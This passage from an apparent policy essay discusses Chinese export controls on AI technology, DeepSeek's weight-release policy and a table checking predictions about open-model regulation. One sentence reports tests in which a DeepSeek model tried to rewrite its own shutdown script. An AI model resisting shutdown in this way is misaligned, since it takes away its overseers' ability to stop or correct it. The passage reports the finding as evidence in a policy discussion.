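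Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and sharing. Webster thought people were reading too much into that line. Xi had also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thought a threat to Chinese computer systems was more likely to cause one.

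The export controls that Beijing proposed on 16 October fit his account quite well. Until a final list takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce asks exporters to register the listed technologies before sending them abroad (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The announcement excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Xinhua (2026) reports that officials intend to ban the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and to restrict technology for finding software flaws. They also promise near-automatic licences for developers who want to make restricted AI technology open source.

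The Chinese government therefore put the check at first publication, the last point at which a government can stop a model from spreading. It is unclear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is also very good at writing malicious code, because the open-source provisions would make its release easy but the ban could forbid it.

AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the two companies' October registrations as state approval, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster. MiniMax described its own more modestly, telling the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration for several recent and forthcoming models, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

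China's draft came four months after the American action against Fable 5, and both governments used export law. But Beijing doesn't seem to have used Washington's approach as a template. Washington restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model, and China's draft doesn't cover such use.

DeepSeek has since set limits of its own in a 12-page policy published on 3 December. The policy includes restrictions on releasing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a model will need separate approvals for DeepSeek's own service and for download. The week before, the consultancy Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. People who download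 the weights don't get those filters, which is a good reason to require separate approvals.

DeepSeek will decide whether to offer a model for download by comparing it with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. This policy is based on marginal risk, so each strong release by a competitor gives DeepSeek more room to publish its own models. A precedent set by Z.ai or Moonshot would then affect DeepSeek's decision through the policy, even if nobody at DeepSeek wanted to imitate them.

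### Which predictions can be checked

| Prediction | Use of precedent | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules could make open release impossible in Europe | Slippery slope | Wrong about the law that passed; nobody tried the 2023 draft |
| SB 1047 would chill open research | Slippery slope | Untestable after the veto |
| Other states would copy California | Template | Right about SB 53, in New York |
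| American limits on open weights would hand the lead to other countries | Slippery slope | Others took the lead without any limits |
| Open models would spread through the economy as open-source software did | Analogy | Partly right; use grew quickly in 2026, but most spending still goes to closed models |
| Open models would help defenders more than attackers | Analogy | Unsettled |
| Beijing would close its best models | Slippery slope | Wrong so far, though Alibaba closed some by its own choice |

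The warning in the July letter may have helped stop an American ban, but officials had dropped four proposals before the letter was written, and the wish to avoid trouble with Beijing was already delaying the Entity List in June. Unless the administration releases records of its internal discussions from late July, it will remain unclear whether the letter changed anyone's mind.

New evidence could settle the question about defenders soonest. Investigators would need to record which models attackers used, and defenders would need to report which flaws they found with open models after closed models had refused to look for them. A fair comparison needs both counts, because attacks alone would favour Amodei and repairs alone would favour the letter.
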